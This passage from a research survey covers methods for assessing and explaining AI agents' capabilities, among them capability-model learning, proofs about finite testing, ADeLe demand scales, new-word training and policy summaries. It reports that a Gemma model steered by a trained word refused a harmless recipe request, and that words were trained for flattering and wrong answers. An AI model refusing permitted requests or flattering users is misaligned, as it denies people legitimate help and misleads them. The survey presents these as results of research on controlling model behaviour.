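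These figures compare PCML with random testing, so they don't show how large the remaining errors were. Before measuring the error, the researchers also removed the rules under which an agent never achieved what it was asked to do. That makes sense for a study of capabilities, but it leaves out the failures that matter most for a safe limit.

The individual findings are easier to interpret:

| Agent | Request | What PCML found |
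|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in MiniGrid | Go to the north-west | Succeeds 10% of the time; also picks up a key and opens a door for no reason |
| GPT-4.1-mini in MiniGrid | Get the blue key in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan, with Llama 3.1 8B | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

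All three kinds of limit appear here. Few users would think to ask whether an agent can pick up a key right beside it, because that sounds easy. SayCan has trouble because its vision system often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together, which is also hard to guess. Both language models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

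The MiniGrid agent also casts doubt on a step in the earlier method. The Zelda assessor replaces specific places with variables, so a win in one part of the grid counts as evidence about every other part. Bramblett and colleagues tried this but gave it up because the descriptions became inaccurate. The agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others connected in the same way, so for an agent like this, success in one place is weak evidence about another.

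### Checking a system after an update

A safe limit can also change. The planetary rover once needed a half-full battery to sample rock and now needs a full one, so a description of it that was once correct is out of date. Nayyar and colleagues use that description and a short record of the rover's recent behaviour to work out which parts of the description need testing again.

New abilities are easier to spot than lost ones. If the rover does something that the old description rules out, that part of the description must be wrong. To find lost abilities, the program takes two states from the record and uses the old description to find the shortest plan for getting from one to the other. If the rover took more steps than that, it may have lost an ability. For example, it may have recharged before sampling, which the old description doesn't require. This method works only if the rover always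 follows the shortest plan it can, because otherwise inefficiency would look like a lost ability.

The program then marks the suspect parts of the description as unknown and tests those. The table compares the average number of questions it needed with the number that a full assessment needed to reach the same accuracy, in tests where half the description had changed:

| Test | Places in the description | Questions, full assessment | Questions, differential assessment |
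|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

The program saves work by retesting a part of the description only when something in the record casts doubt on it, so the new description can contain errors, whereas a full assessment ends with a completely accurate one. In these tests, the record was a single run of ten actions. The new description was at least 70% accurate in five of the six test problems even when more than half of it had changed, and at least 50% accurate in all six when everything had changed.

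The danger is that users can't tell outdated lines from correct ones. Differential assessment suits a small update, but after a major one the system should be assessed again from scratch. Nayyar and colleagues don't say how much change should trigger a new assessment. Their method assumes that the same action always has the same result, so it can't detect that a system has become less reliable.

### What a finite number of tests can't certify

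All of these programs run a limited number of tests and then describe situations they haven't tested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that, in general, a limited number of tests can't certify a rule-like capability, such as "always adds correctly".

Their proof concerns a system that either passes or fails in each of 2ⁿ situations. A tester who can't see inside the system wants to estimate the number of failures to within *M*. A coin toss decides which of two systems the tester gets. One never fails. The other fails in a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive situations, at a random position. If the tester runs *T* tests, the chance that any of them lands in the block is at most

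*T* × (2*M* + 1) / 2ⁿ

If *T* is small enough to keep this at or below a quarter, the tester sees only successes at least three-quarters of the time, whichever system it is. An estimate of *M* or less is too low for the faulty system by more than *M*, and any higher estimate is too high for the perfect one. The tester is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results are all the same.

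With *n* = 40, there are about a trillion situations. If *M* is 500, some 275 million tests can't reliably distinguish a perfect system from one with 1,001 failures. The faulty system can be simple, because a program can produce such a block of failures with two comparisons, "at least this number" and "at most that number".

Average performance is easier to measure, because 1,001 failures in a trillion hardly change it. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 random tests are enough to estimate any system's failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But the estimate holds only for the mix of situations the tests were drawn from. Wu and colleagues show that certifying performance in many different settings can take a number of tests proportional to the number of settings. If the settings overlap enough, one pool of tests can cover them all, and the total is much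 smaller.

A tester can certify a rule if they can exclude some kinds of failure beforehand. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which select certain digits of a binary number and check whether an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a system is known to compute some parity function, each random test has an even chance of exposing a wrong guess about which one, and ten tests would all miss the error less than one time in a thousand.

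The Zelda assessor and QACE rely on a restriction of this kind. They assume that a precondition is a list of separate requirements, each about one statement. A hidden requirement such as "Link doesn't have the key" then causes failures in every situation where he has it, so the failures can't be limited to a few situations, and the assessor finds them by testing with Link holding the key.

With seven statements, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible lists of requirements. If the capability could succeed or fail independently in each of the 128 situations, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. PCML allows all of these patterns, so its guarantee requires tests in every situation. A tester who assumes that a system behaves simply needs far fewer tests than one who assumes less.

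The tests may not reveal that the assumption is wrong. If the café robot dropped only red cups, only at table 6, and only when its battery was nearly empty, QACE's format could not express this, and a few dozen runs might never produce it. An honest report would therefore include the assumptions as well as the results. Wu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for certificates of capability.

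### Common scales for every task

Predicates suit a system with one job, but nobody could list the predicates for everything people ask a general chatbot to do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which describes every task and every model on the same 18 scales.

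Eleven of the scales measure mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

ADeLe works in three steps:

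1. A language model rates test questions on all 18 scales, using written rules with examples for each level. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way.
2. The model under test answers the questions. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. The language model rates a new task on the same scales, and a program compares the ratings with the abilities of the model under test.

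In an example with only four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing the two sets of numbers gives both a prediction and an explanation. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

This can resolve apparent contradictions. Microsoft Research's *ADeLe* (2026) reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand very different levels of reasoning. It also reports that the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive this is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues found that their predictions were better than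 those of other trained predictors, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

ADeLe covers two of the three reasons for being outside a safe limit, because it can predict that a model will fail at a task or succeed only sometimes. But it scores answers as right or wrong, so it wouldn't detect a problem like a flat tyre if the task still succeeded. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies that affect safety. ADeLe also can't guarantee that a model is free of the small, hidden blocks of failures in Wu and colleagues' proof, because it predicts from general patterns of difficulty.

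ADeLe's rating rules are easier for a lay user to read than its profiles. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the tendencies of AI systems as well as their abilities, calls the rules "human-interpretable", and each one is in ordinary language. But Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* shows the profile as a radar chart, a web-like diagram whose 18 spokes have labels such as "VO", "MCr" and "KNn". To use the chart, someone would have to learn the codes, rate their own task on every scale and compare the two sets of numbers.

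The numbers are also easy to misread. A score of 3 means that the model fails about half the time at level 3, not that it can be relied on for tasks up to that level. Someone who needs a success rate of 95% has to stay well below level 3, and the chart doesn't show how far below. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the rating rules were clear by comparing a language model's ratings with people's. This is evidence that the rules are clear to raters, but it doesn't show that a customer could use the chart to choose a chatbot.

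A program that rates users' tasks for them and gives the result in a sentence would serve most users better, for example that the model will probably get a question wrong because it requires more legal knowledge than the model has shown. It could also use the trained predictor, which Zhou and colleagues recommend over comparing profiles directly.

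## When the user has no word for what matters

A system can give an explanation such as "the model will probably fail because the question requires too much legal knowledge" only if its vocabulary has a term for legal knowledge. All the methods described so far depend on a list of terms that somebody supplied, and that list may leave out the term that matters.

A concept is missing from the user's vocabulary if two detailed states *s* and *s*′ have the same description, *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′), but a statement about what the system can do is true in *s* and false in *s*′. Whether a concept is missing therefore depends on the statement as well as the vocabulary.

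### A harmless omission and a harmful one

Verma and colleagues left the direction the player faces out of the vocabularies for all four of their games, although some keystrokes depend on it. The Zelda vocabulary, for example, has no predicate for the direction Link faces, but "Link can defeat Ganon" is still accurate because Link can turn round first.

This is harmless only while turning is safe. In an invented version of the game, Ganon kills Link if Link spends more than one keystroke beside him. Link then wins if he arrives facing Ganon and loses if he has to turn. The seven predicates haven't changed, but "Link can defeat Ganon" is now false in some of the states that satisfy its precondition.

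Battery charge is a more realistic example. An invented household robot can't recharge itself, and its user has words for where the robot is, where the tea is and whether the robot is holding it, but not for the robot's charge. A trip to the kitchen and back uses 10% of the battery. An assessor starts the robot with a full battery, sees it fetch the tea, and concludes that the robot can fetch tea whenever it is in the living room and the tea is in the kitchen. With 5% of its charge left, the robot still meets that precondition but stops halfway.

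The theorem that descriptions are realizable doesn't apply here, because it assumes local connectivity, and this robot can't move freely between states with the same description. It can go from 100% to 5% by driving around and returning to its starting point, but it can't get back to 100%.

If the robot could recharge itself, the description would be correct again, although the tea might arrive three hours late. A user who minds the delay would also need a concept for time.

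Testing the robot at different charge levels would reveal the failures but not their cause. If a quarter of the tests began with too little charge, a method that learns probabilities would report a success rate of 75%. A user who took the failures for bad luck would tell the robot to try again, which wouldn't help, as with the café robot that never picks up plates.

Verma and colleagues say their approach works even if the user's vocabulary is imprecise. The facing example supports them, but the battery example shows that how well it works depends heavily on which concept is missing.

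### How a program can notice the gap

A program can detect the failures that a missing precondition causes. In contrastive explanation, it searches the user's concepts for that precondition, and if it eliminates every candidate, it takes this as a sign that the user's vocabulary lacks the concept. Sreedharan and colleagues treat alternatives that cost too much in a similar way, with the program reporting a gap if it can't find a combination of concepts that accounts for the extra cost.

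This alarm can be false, because a classifier's mistake can eliminate the correct precondition and leave no candidates even though the vocabulary is complete.

The program can also fail to detect that a concept is missing. Suppose the true precondition isn't in the vocabulary, and the action happened to fail while a bird was overhead, which is true in only 0.05% of states. "No bird overhead" is then a candidate. If birds have nothing to do with the action, this candidate has a 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 78%, chance of surviving 500 states in which the action works. If it does, the program would wrongly explain that the action failed because of the bird. Starting from 0.5, its confidence would be only about 0.56, but it had similarly low confidence in its correct answers about the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*. A low score could therefore mean either that the right concept is missing or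 that it is in the vocabulary but true in most states.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe a related risk in systems that learn from people. If someone demonstrates a task, the system may interpret the demonstration using only the concepts it has, even if the person had something else in mind. They suggest that the system always keep some uncertainty about its interpretation.

Harmful side effects are harder to notice because the task still succeeds. Suppose the household robot scratches the floor on its way to the kitchen, and the vocabulary has no term for scratches. The robot delivers the tea, so the test counts as a success. A scratched floor and an unscratched floor have the same description, so the assessor loses the evidence when it deletes repeated descriptions.

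If the simulator models scratches, a program could list every detail that changed while the description stayed the same. But most of those details would be trivial, and the program couldn't tell that a scratch matters more than a shadow without knowing what people care about. If the simulator doesn't model scratches, someone has to watch the real robot to notice them.

### Asking the user for more concepts

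Users already know many of the missing concepts. Anyone with a phone understands battery charge, for example, and the robot's vocabulary lacks it only because nobody thought to include it. The simplest remedy is to ask users for the missing concepts.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an open request for concepts may produce irrelevant ones, so they suggest giving the user a hint. The system could show a saliency map, an image highlighting the parts of the scene that most influenced its decision, and ask which concepts are relevant there. It would then test each suggestion before using it in an explanation.

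They propose this as future work and don't test it. It should work best when the missing concept is visible. The students who supplied the Sokoban concepts had first seen examples from *Pac-Man*, and they listed the switch and the pink cells, both visible on the screen. But a robot's charge may not be visible in the scene, and a saliency map might highlight only the tea. Saliency maps can also be hard to interpret. In the same paper's user study, people who saw them took longer to finish a game than people who got explanations in words, even though the maps highlighted the switch.

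A program can fill some gaps by combining concepts the user already has. If Joe can move left when he has a sword or when there is no skull on his left, the program can join the two concepts with "or". Sreedharan and colleagues show that any precondition that is a logical combination of existing concepts can be rewritten as a list of these "or" combinations, all of which must hold. They note that a program can work out the combinations in advance, without any effort from the user.

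Combining concepts is less practical with a large vocabulary, because each concept can appear in a compound as it is, appear negated, or be left out. Ten concepts give about 59,000 possible compounds, and the 18 in the Sokoban switch game give about 387 million. A compound with more than a few parts would also be a poor explanation.

### Using experts' concepts

Sometimes an expert has a concept that the user lacks. In Connect 4, players drop tokens into a grid and try to get four in a row. An experienced player would see at once that a move matters because it blocks the opponent's three in a row, but a beginner may not. In *State2Explanation* (2023), Das, Chernova and Kim trained a program to match explanations of this kind to an AI system's moves.

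They set three requirements for a concept. It must come from human knowledge of the task, so "capturing a queen" qualifies but a higher value in the program's calculations doesn't. It must relate to the goal, which rules out "knight in A4" but not "king safety". It must also apply to many situations, and they want it to be more general than preconditions such as "no skull on the left".

The program has two parts. One converts the current and previous states of the game into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for an explanation in English. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

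(distance between the two embeddings − *y*)²

Here *y* is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. At a distance of 0.1, a matching pair adds 0.01 to the loss and a mismatched pair adds 0.81, so training moves the mismatched pair apart. To explain a new move, the program picks the explanation whose embedding is closest to the game's embedding.

Das and colleagues trained their model on about three million examples from Connect 4 and two million from Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The model found the right explanation about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander. The researchers also used its matches to decide which moves to reward when training the AI system, and the Connect 4 system learned faster than one rewarded only for the result.

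They then tested whether the explanations helped people play, with 75 participants in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander, about 15 per group. Participants played, watched an expert program and played again. In Connect 4, those who read the concept-based explanations improved more than those given no explanation, those told only the move, and those told the move and its numerical value.

The same kind of explanation didn't measurably help in Lunar Lander. Several concepts apply at almost every moment of that game, and "decrease velocity" applies until the end. Participants who received explanations improved significantly more than those who didn't only when the program both left out the less urgent concepts and combined repeated explanations into one statement about the next few steps. Adding concepts to a vocabulary can therefore make explanations worse unless something also selects among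 them.

This method passes on experts' concepts but doesn't discover missing ones. Experts write the list of concepts and the rules for when each applies, and the program learns to reproduce their judgments. If a move matters for a reason they left out, the program can only choose the closest explanation it has or report that no concept applies. Das and colleagues acknowledge that fields such as robotics may need other sources of concepts, such as expert commentary or recordings of people thinking aloud.

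### Teaching people concepts that nobody has named

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. Some of what it learned may be new even to experts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn it.

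They extracted the concepts in four steps:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched its internal numbers for a pattern that was stronger in the preferred lines. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They checked whether another AI system could learn the concept from examples.
3. They checked whether the concept contained information that was absent from human games.
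4. They chose chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and turned them into puzzles.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles, took part in the study. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. All four scored higher in the last phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

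The results are promising, but the samples are small. If the puzzles were split equally between the phases, each phase had 12 to 16 puzzles. A gain of 6 percentage points would then be one more correct answer out of 16, and a gain of 42 points would be five more out of 12. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell how much they would have improved from practice alone. The paper also describes a case in which the learning failed.

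The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name or definition for any concept. Schut and colleagues note that this avoids the need for new language. But it also makes the concepts hard to pass on, because a player who has learned one may be able to use it but not explain it.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and AI systems need new words for each other's concepts. A useful word has to be specific enough to convey something, general enough to use often, and possible for people to learn. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can best learn what is just beyond what they can do alone, and suggest that this is why Schut and colleagues chose chess champions.

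One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. The rest of the model stays the same, so its behaviour doesn't change unless someone uses the new word.

Researchers taught Google's Gemma model a new word for "diverse". They repeatedly asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its average chance of finding the number was about 20% even after 100 tries. Adding the word to the request made its guesses much more varied.

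Another experiment used a new word to convey information in the opposite direction, from machine to human. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained the word to represent what it rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused a harmless request for a tiramisu recipe. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest, so the researchers could learn something about Gemma's ratings from the word. The effect was modest, with "extremely" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's scale and "extremely not" answers averaging 3.2.

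A follow-up study tested whether a model can explain such a word in English. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven kinds of answer and asked a small Gemma model what each word meant. To check a description, they put it in the request in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%):

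| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refuses | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the model's training examples didn't describe the words. But this test measures whether a description works on the model, not whether a person would understand it. In an earlier, informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Hewitt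 and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

The researchers chose all seven kinds of answer, so each already has a simple English description. The results show that a model can learn a new word and often describe it, but not that it could do the same for a concept people have never named.

### Whose words should an explanation use?

Kambhampati and colleagues want AI systems to explain themselves in symbols that people already understand. They think that having people learn the system's own representations would be a poor way to design the future. They also reject exchanging images, videos and recordings of movement, because these take too much effort to interpret when a task has many steps. They suggest that people developed language to avoid this effort. Shared symbols also let people give the system advice, such as a rule it should follow, without demonstrating every case.

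Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues say that the responsibility for using the user's vocabulary should fall "squarely on the AI systems". On this view, when a user doesn't understand an explanation, the system is at fault.

Hewitt and colleagues argue against a similar position, that people already have all the words they need. They accept that a long enough description could perhaps convey any concept, but say that long descriptions are hard to use in conversation and to combine with other ideas. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and couldn't form words like "houseboat".

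They also think familiar words can mislead. When OpenAI researchers found a part of a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has the same concept of sentiment as a person, which may not be true. A new word would remind people to check.

There is some evidence from chess that an AI's concepts do differ from human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain concepts without names, because they may represent the human ones in a form the test missed.

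The two groups disagree less than it first appears. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a system with superhuman abilities may have to teach people new concepts, and suggest borrowing methods from tutoring software. Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept doesn't make people understand it. They do disagree about how much an explanation loses when it uses only familiar words. For familiar concepts, the average of 83% for the model's own descriptions suggests the loss is often small. For unfamiliar ones, these experiments don't show how large it is.

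For a non-expert with little time, familiar words are the only practical place to start. The grandmasters had spent years studying chess and still needed dozens of puzzles, and someone who wants a robot to fetch tea is unlikely to study 48 examples of how it moves. Invented words may be more useful as controls, because a user could ask for "diverse" answers in the new sense without knowing how the model represents it. A developer would still have to train the word and check that it works.

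Familiar words can also describe most of what users need to know about safe limits. Users can usually describe a result bad enough to reject, such as "the robot scratches the floor", at least after seeing it. The conditions that cause the scratches may be harder to describe if they depend on a pattern in the robot's network that people can't perceive. A new word for that pattern wouldn't help users avoid the problem, because they couldn't tell when the pattern was present. A program that could detect it might instead warn them that the robot is likely to scratch the floor, much as a warning light lets a driver stop the car without understanding oil pressure.

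## Chosen examples, written summaries and systems that describe themselves

Users can also learn about a system without first agreeing on a list of concepts. They can watch recordings of it, read a description that a language model wrote after studying its behaviour, or ask the system itself if it runs on a language model. Baier and colleagues still list how to communicate a complex policy among their field's open questions.

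### Choosing which moments to show

Most users won't watch more than a few minutes of video, so a person or a program has to pick the clips. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks them automatically, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. The system plays many games while the algorithm scores every state for importance. The viewer then sees the highest-scoring states, each with a few steps of context. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines the summary as a set of *k* clips, each *l* steps long.

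The score comes from the system's action values. Many systems that learn by trial and error store an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how well things will go if they take action *a* in state *s* and then carry on as usual. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the Zelda-like game also had a pit that Link can't climb out of, and each value was the chance of winning. Three states might then score as follows:

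| State | Value of the best key | Value of the worst key | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link is in the open, far from Ganon | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Link is next to Ganon and facing him | 0.95 (defeat him) | 0 (walk into him) | 0.95 |
| Link is in the pit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HIGHLIGHTS would show the fight, because the choice of key matters most there. In the open, a wrong key sets Link back only a step or two, and in the pit no key makes any difference. Showing the fight makes sense for a viewer who wants to judge how well the system plays, but the pit gets the lowest score even though users would want to know about it.

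The moment before the fall could still score highly, because one key leads into the pit and the others avoid it. But HIGHLIGHTS relies on the system's own value estimates, so it is weakest on dangers the system has missed. If the system hasn't learned that the pit is deadly, it gives all the keys similar values at the edge, and HIGHLIGHTS skips that state too.

HIGHLIGHTS also selects very few moments. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) made videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. They used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that avoids showing near-identical moments, to choose 20 highlights from 300 games per agent. One agent's games averaged about 20 steps, so the program picked 20 moments from about 6,000.

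*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can look the same in such videos but differ greatly in ability if they act alike in the important states and differently elsewhere. A paper on policy summaries in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) objects that importance scores don't account for what the viewer already believes. Its method chooses the demonstrations that would do most to correct the viewer's beliefs about the agent's goals.

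Other researchers change what the clips contain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that runs the policy from selected starting states to show how it might behave in conditions unlike those in training. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes adding clips of a robot acting badly and asking viewers to explain to themselves what its policy is, because both techniques help in classrooms.

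HIGHLIGHTS needs the agent's action values, so it doesn't treat the system as a complete black box. A company that keeps its policy private may not release these values, and a hand-written policy may not have any. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the values from records of the agent's past behaviour. It also tests a score that doesn't need the values. A program learns to imitate the agent from a summary, and the summary scores well if the program correctly predicts the agent's actions in states it hasn't seen. This is a stricter test than importance, although a person may not learn from the summary as the program does.

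### Letting users ask for clips

HIGHLIGHTS does not let users choose what they see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that finds clips to match a user's request. In pilot studies, people wrote requests in their own words, such as "The Frog can jump longer", about an agent playing the arcade game *Frogger*. These were often too ambiguous for the program to use. The final version has drop-down menus of predicates that an expert chose, so this method still needs a shared vocabulary.

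A request describes how the clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. In a driving game, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. The program turns this into a formula:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

F means "at some point from now on" and G means "always from now on", so "F G lane 4" requires the clip to finish in lane 4. The program then searches a library of recordings for clips that satisfy the formula. The menus for the driving game allow 5 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 40 = 30,000 different requests, and the user doesn't need to know any logic.

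Amitai and Amir's team found that people without a technical background could understand and write these requests. Participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults when they used the system than when they watched a fixed set of clips.

But the library contains only what the agent has already done. A user who asked to see Link defeat Ganon while holding the key would get no clips from the invented policy that can't do this. The user would also get none from a policy that could do it but never had a reason to, so only a test can tell the two policies apart.

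### Descriptions written by a language model

Clips leave the viewer to work out the pattern. Admoni and colleagues' system, SySLLM, gives that job to a language model:

1. A program describes in words what the agent sees and does at each step, for example that it is facing a locked door with a key to the left and moves forward.
2. It records these captions for 50 games, or for five in a longer survival game called Crafter, together with the rewards the agent received.
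3. GPT-4-turbo reads the captions and an account of the task, then writes several summaries. If the record is too long, it summarises parts of it and then combines those summaries.
4. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, averages them, and picks a summary at a middling distance from the average. Summaries close to the average tend to be vague, while distant ones contain details specific to a few games.

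In an earlier version of the work, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, generated ten candidate summaries for each agent.

One agent could see only a few cells around it. The summary described it as moving forward until it meets an obstacle, then turning and following the right-hand wall. A viewer might need many clips to notice this.

The user doesn't have to supply any concepts, but somebody has to write the program that produces the captions, and that program uses a vocabulary the user can't see. If the captions for a household robot never mention its battery, the language model can't infer that the robot stops when its charge is low.

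To check the summaries, the researchers asked graduate students who trained such agents to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summary. They split all the summaries into separate points. Each point in the model's summary scored 1 if one of these experts agreed with it, 0.5 if one partly agreed and 0 otherwise, and the summary's score was the average of its points. The average across eight agents was 0.839, so about a sixth of the content lacked support. The model's summaries also covered 84% of what the experts had written.

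These scores could be too low or too high. The experts saw two minutes of play while the model read dozens of games, so some points they rejected may have been true. They also judged many of the model's points after reading them, and it is easy to agree with a plausible statement. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

In a study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to the HIGHLIGHTS video, but those who had read text were not significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent than those who had watched clips. One participant liked that the text explained why the agent seemed to turn at random corners. Another thought it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The text could not have revealed these, because the language model was given only the captions and rewards and had to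 guess at any reasons it included.

### What the language model assumes

These guesses go wrong in a predictable way. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of how simulated robots behaved in a damaged building. An engineer robot clears rubble and a medic robot treats the people underneath. Some robots followed a "rescue" strategy, clearing rubble as soon as they found it, while others followed a "search" strategy, exploring every room first.

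The researchers picked moments when both strategies called for the same move, and asked GPT-4 to explain it. GPT-4 received either no information about the robot's past behaviour, a sample of its past moves, or a decision path. To get a decision path, a program first trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action, to imitate the robot. The path is the list of questions and answers that leads to the current move. A human expert then checked 20 explanations for each combination:

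| What GPT-4 received about the robot's behaviour | Correct strategy, rescue robot | Correct strategy, search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |
| A sample of past moves | 60% | 0% |
| A decision path | 90% | 90% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 assumed that a robot in a disaster would try to rescue people, as a sensible robot would. It therefore looked fairly accurate when the robot behaved sensibly but failed completely when it didn't. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding a system's limits, because users most need an explanation when the system behaves unexpectedly.

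The decision path fixed much but not all of this. For the search robot, GPT-4 named the correct strategy 90% of the time but the specific goal, such as the room the robot was heading for, only 35%. The decision tree is also a copy of the policy, so a correct reading of the tree can still be wrong about the robot. Zhang and colleagues accept this and argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful.

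Readers are poor at catching the errors. The researchers asked 29 people to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations, and found no significant relationship between what they marked and the actual errors. Participants also didn't significantly prefer explanations based on decision paths to those based on past moves, even though the decision paths helped them more in predicting the robot's next move. In interviews, some said an explanation that didn't fit this robot could still be right for a different one.

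The driving experiments by Gyevnár and colleagues also suggest that fluent text can add very little. A language model acting as judge picked a vehicle's goal from four options. It was right 56% of the time with no explanation and 45–59% of the time with explanations that five other models wrote from the scene alone. When those models could run what-if tests in a simulator, the range rose to 50–73%.

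*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain an agent's decisions, using a second model that learns to reward good explanations. Both people and language models predicted the agent's decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of models trained with standard methods.

### Turning a description back into behaviour

If readers can't spot errors in a description, a program can look for them by following the description and comparing the results with the system's behaviour. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* for three simple control games and a program that tilts mobile-phone antennas. Their system answers questions such as "When will you uptilt?" with a list of conditions, for example that interference is below medium and throughput is low.

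A language model translates the user's question into a database search, but a fixed template writes the answer, because the three language models that the researchers tried for this step left out information and made mistakes. The program then turns the answers into rules and checks how often the rules choose the same action as the policy and how well they perform when they control the system in place of the policy.

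On average, the rules matched the policy's action about 80% of the time when each measurement had five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and about 75% of the time with only "low" and "high". Terra and colleagues also tested Hayes and Shah's 2017 method with two levels. It produced no explanation in two of the four settings, because every combination of "low" and "high" occurred with at least one of the actions.

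A good match doesn't guarantee good performance. In a game that involves balancing a pole, one set of rules agreed with the policy 73% of the time but kept the pole up for only about 17% of the longest time recorded, because a few wrong moves are enough to drop it. The antennas were more forgiving:

| What controls the antennas | Agreement with the policy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| The original policy | – | 11.08 |
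| Rules with two levels | 70% | 10.88 |
| Rules with six levels | 80% | 10.10 |

The rules that described the policy less accurately worked better for controlling the antenna. Good advice for controlling an antenna can therefore be a poor account of how this system does it, and a user who wants to predict the system needs an accurate account.

The words in the answers can also change meaning. An engineer may call a signal "high" above 13 decibels, while the program finds that a threshold of 10 separates the policy's actions better. With that threshold, the explanation is more accurate, but "high" doesn't mean what the engineer expects. Terra and colleagues let experts set the thresholds themselves, which avoids the misunderstanding but may make the explanation less accurate.

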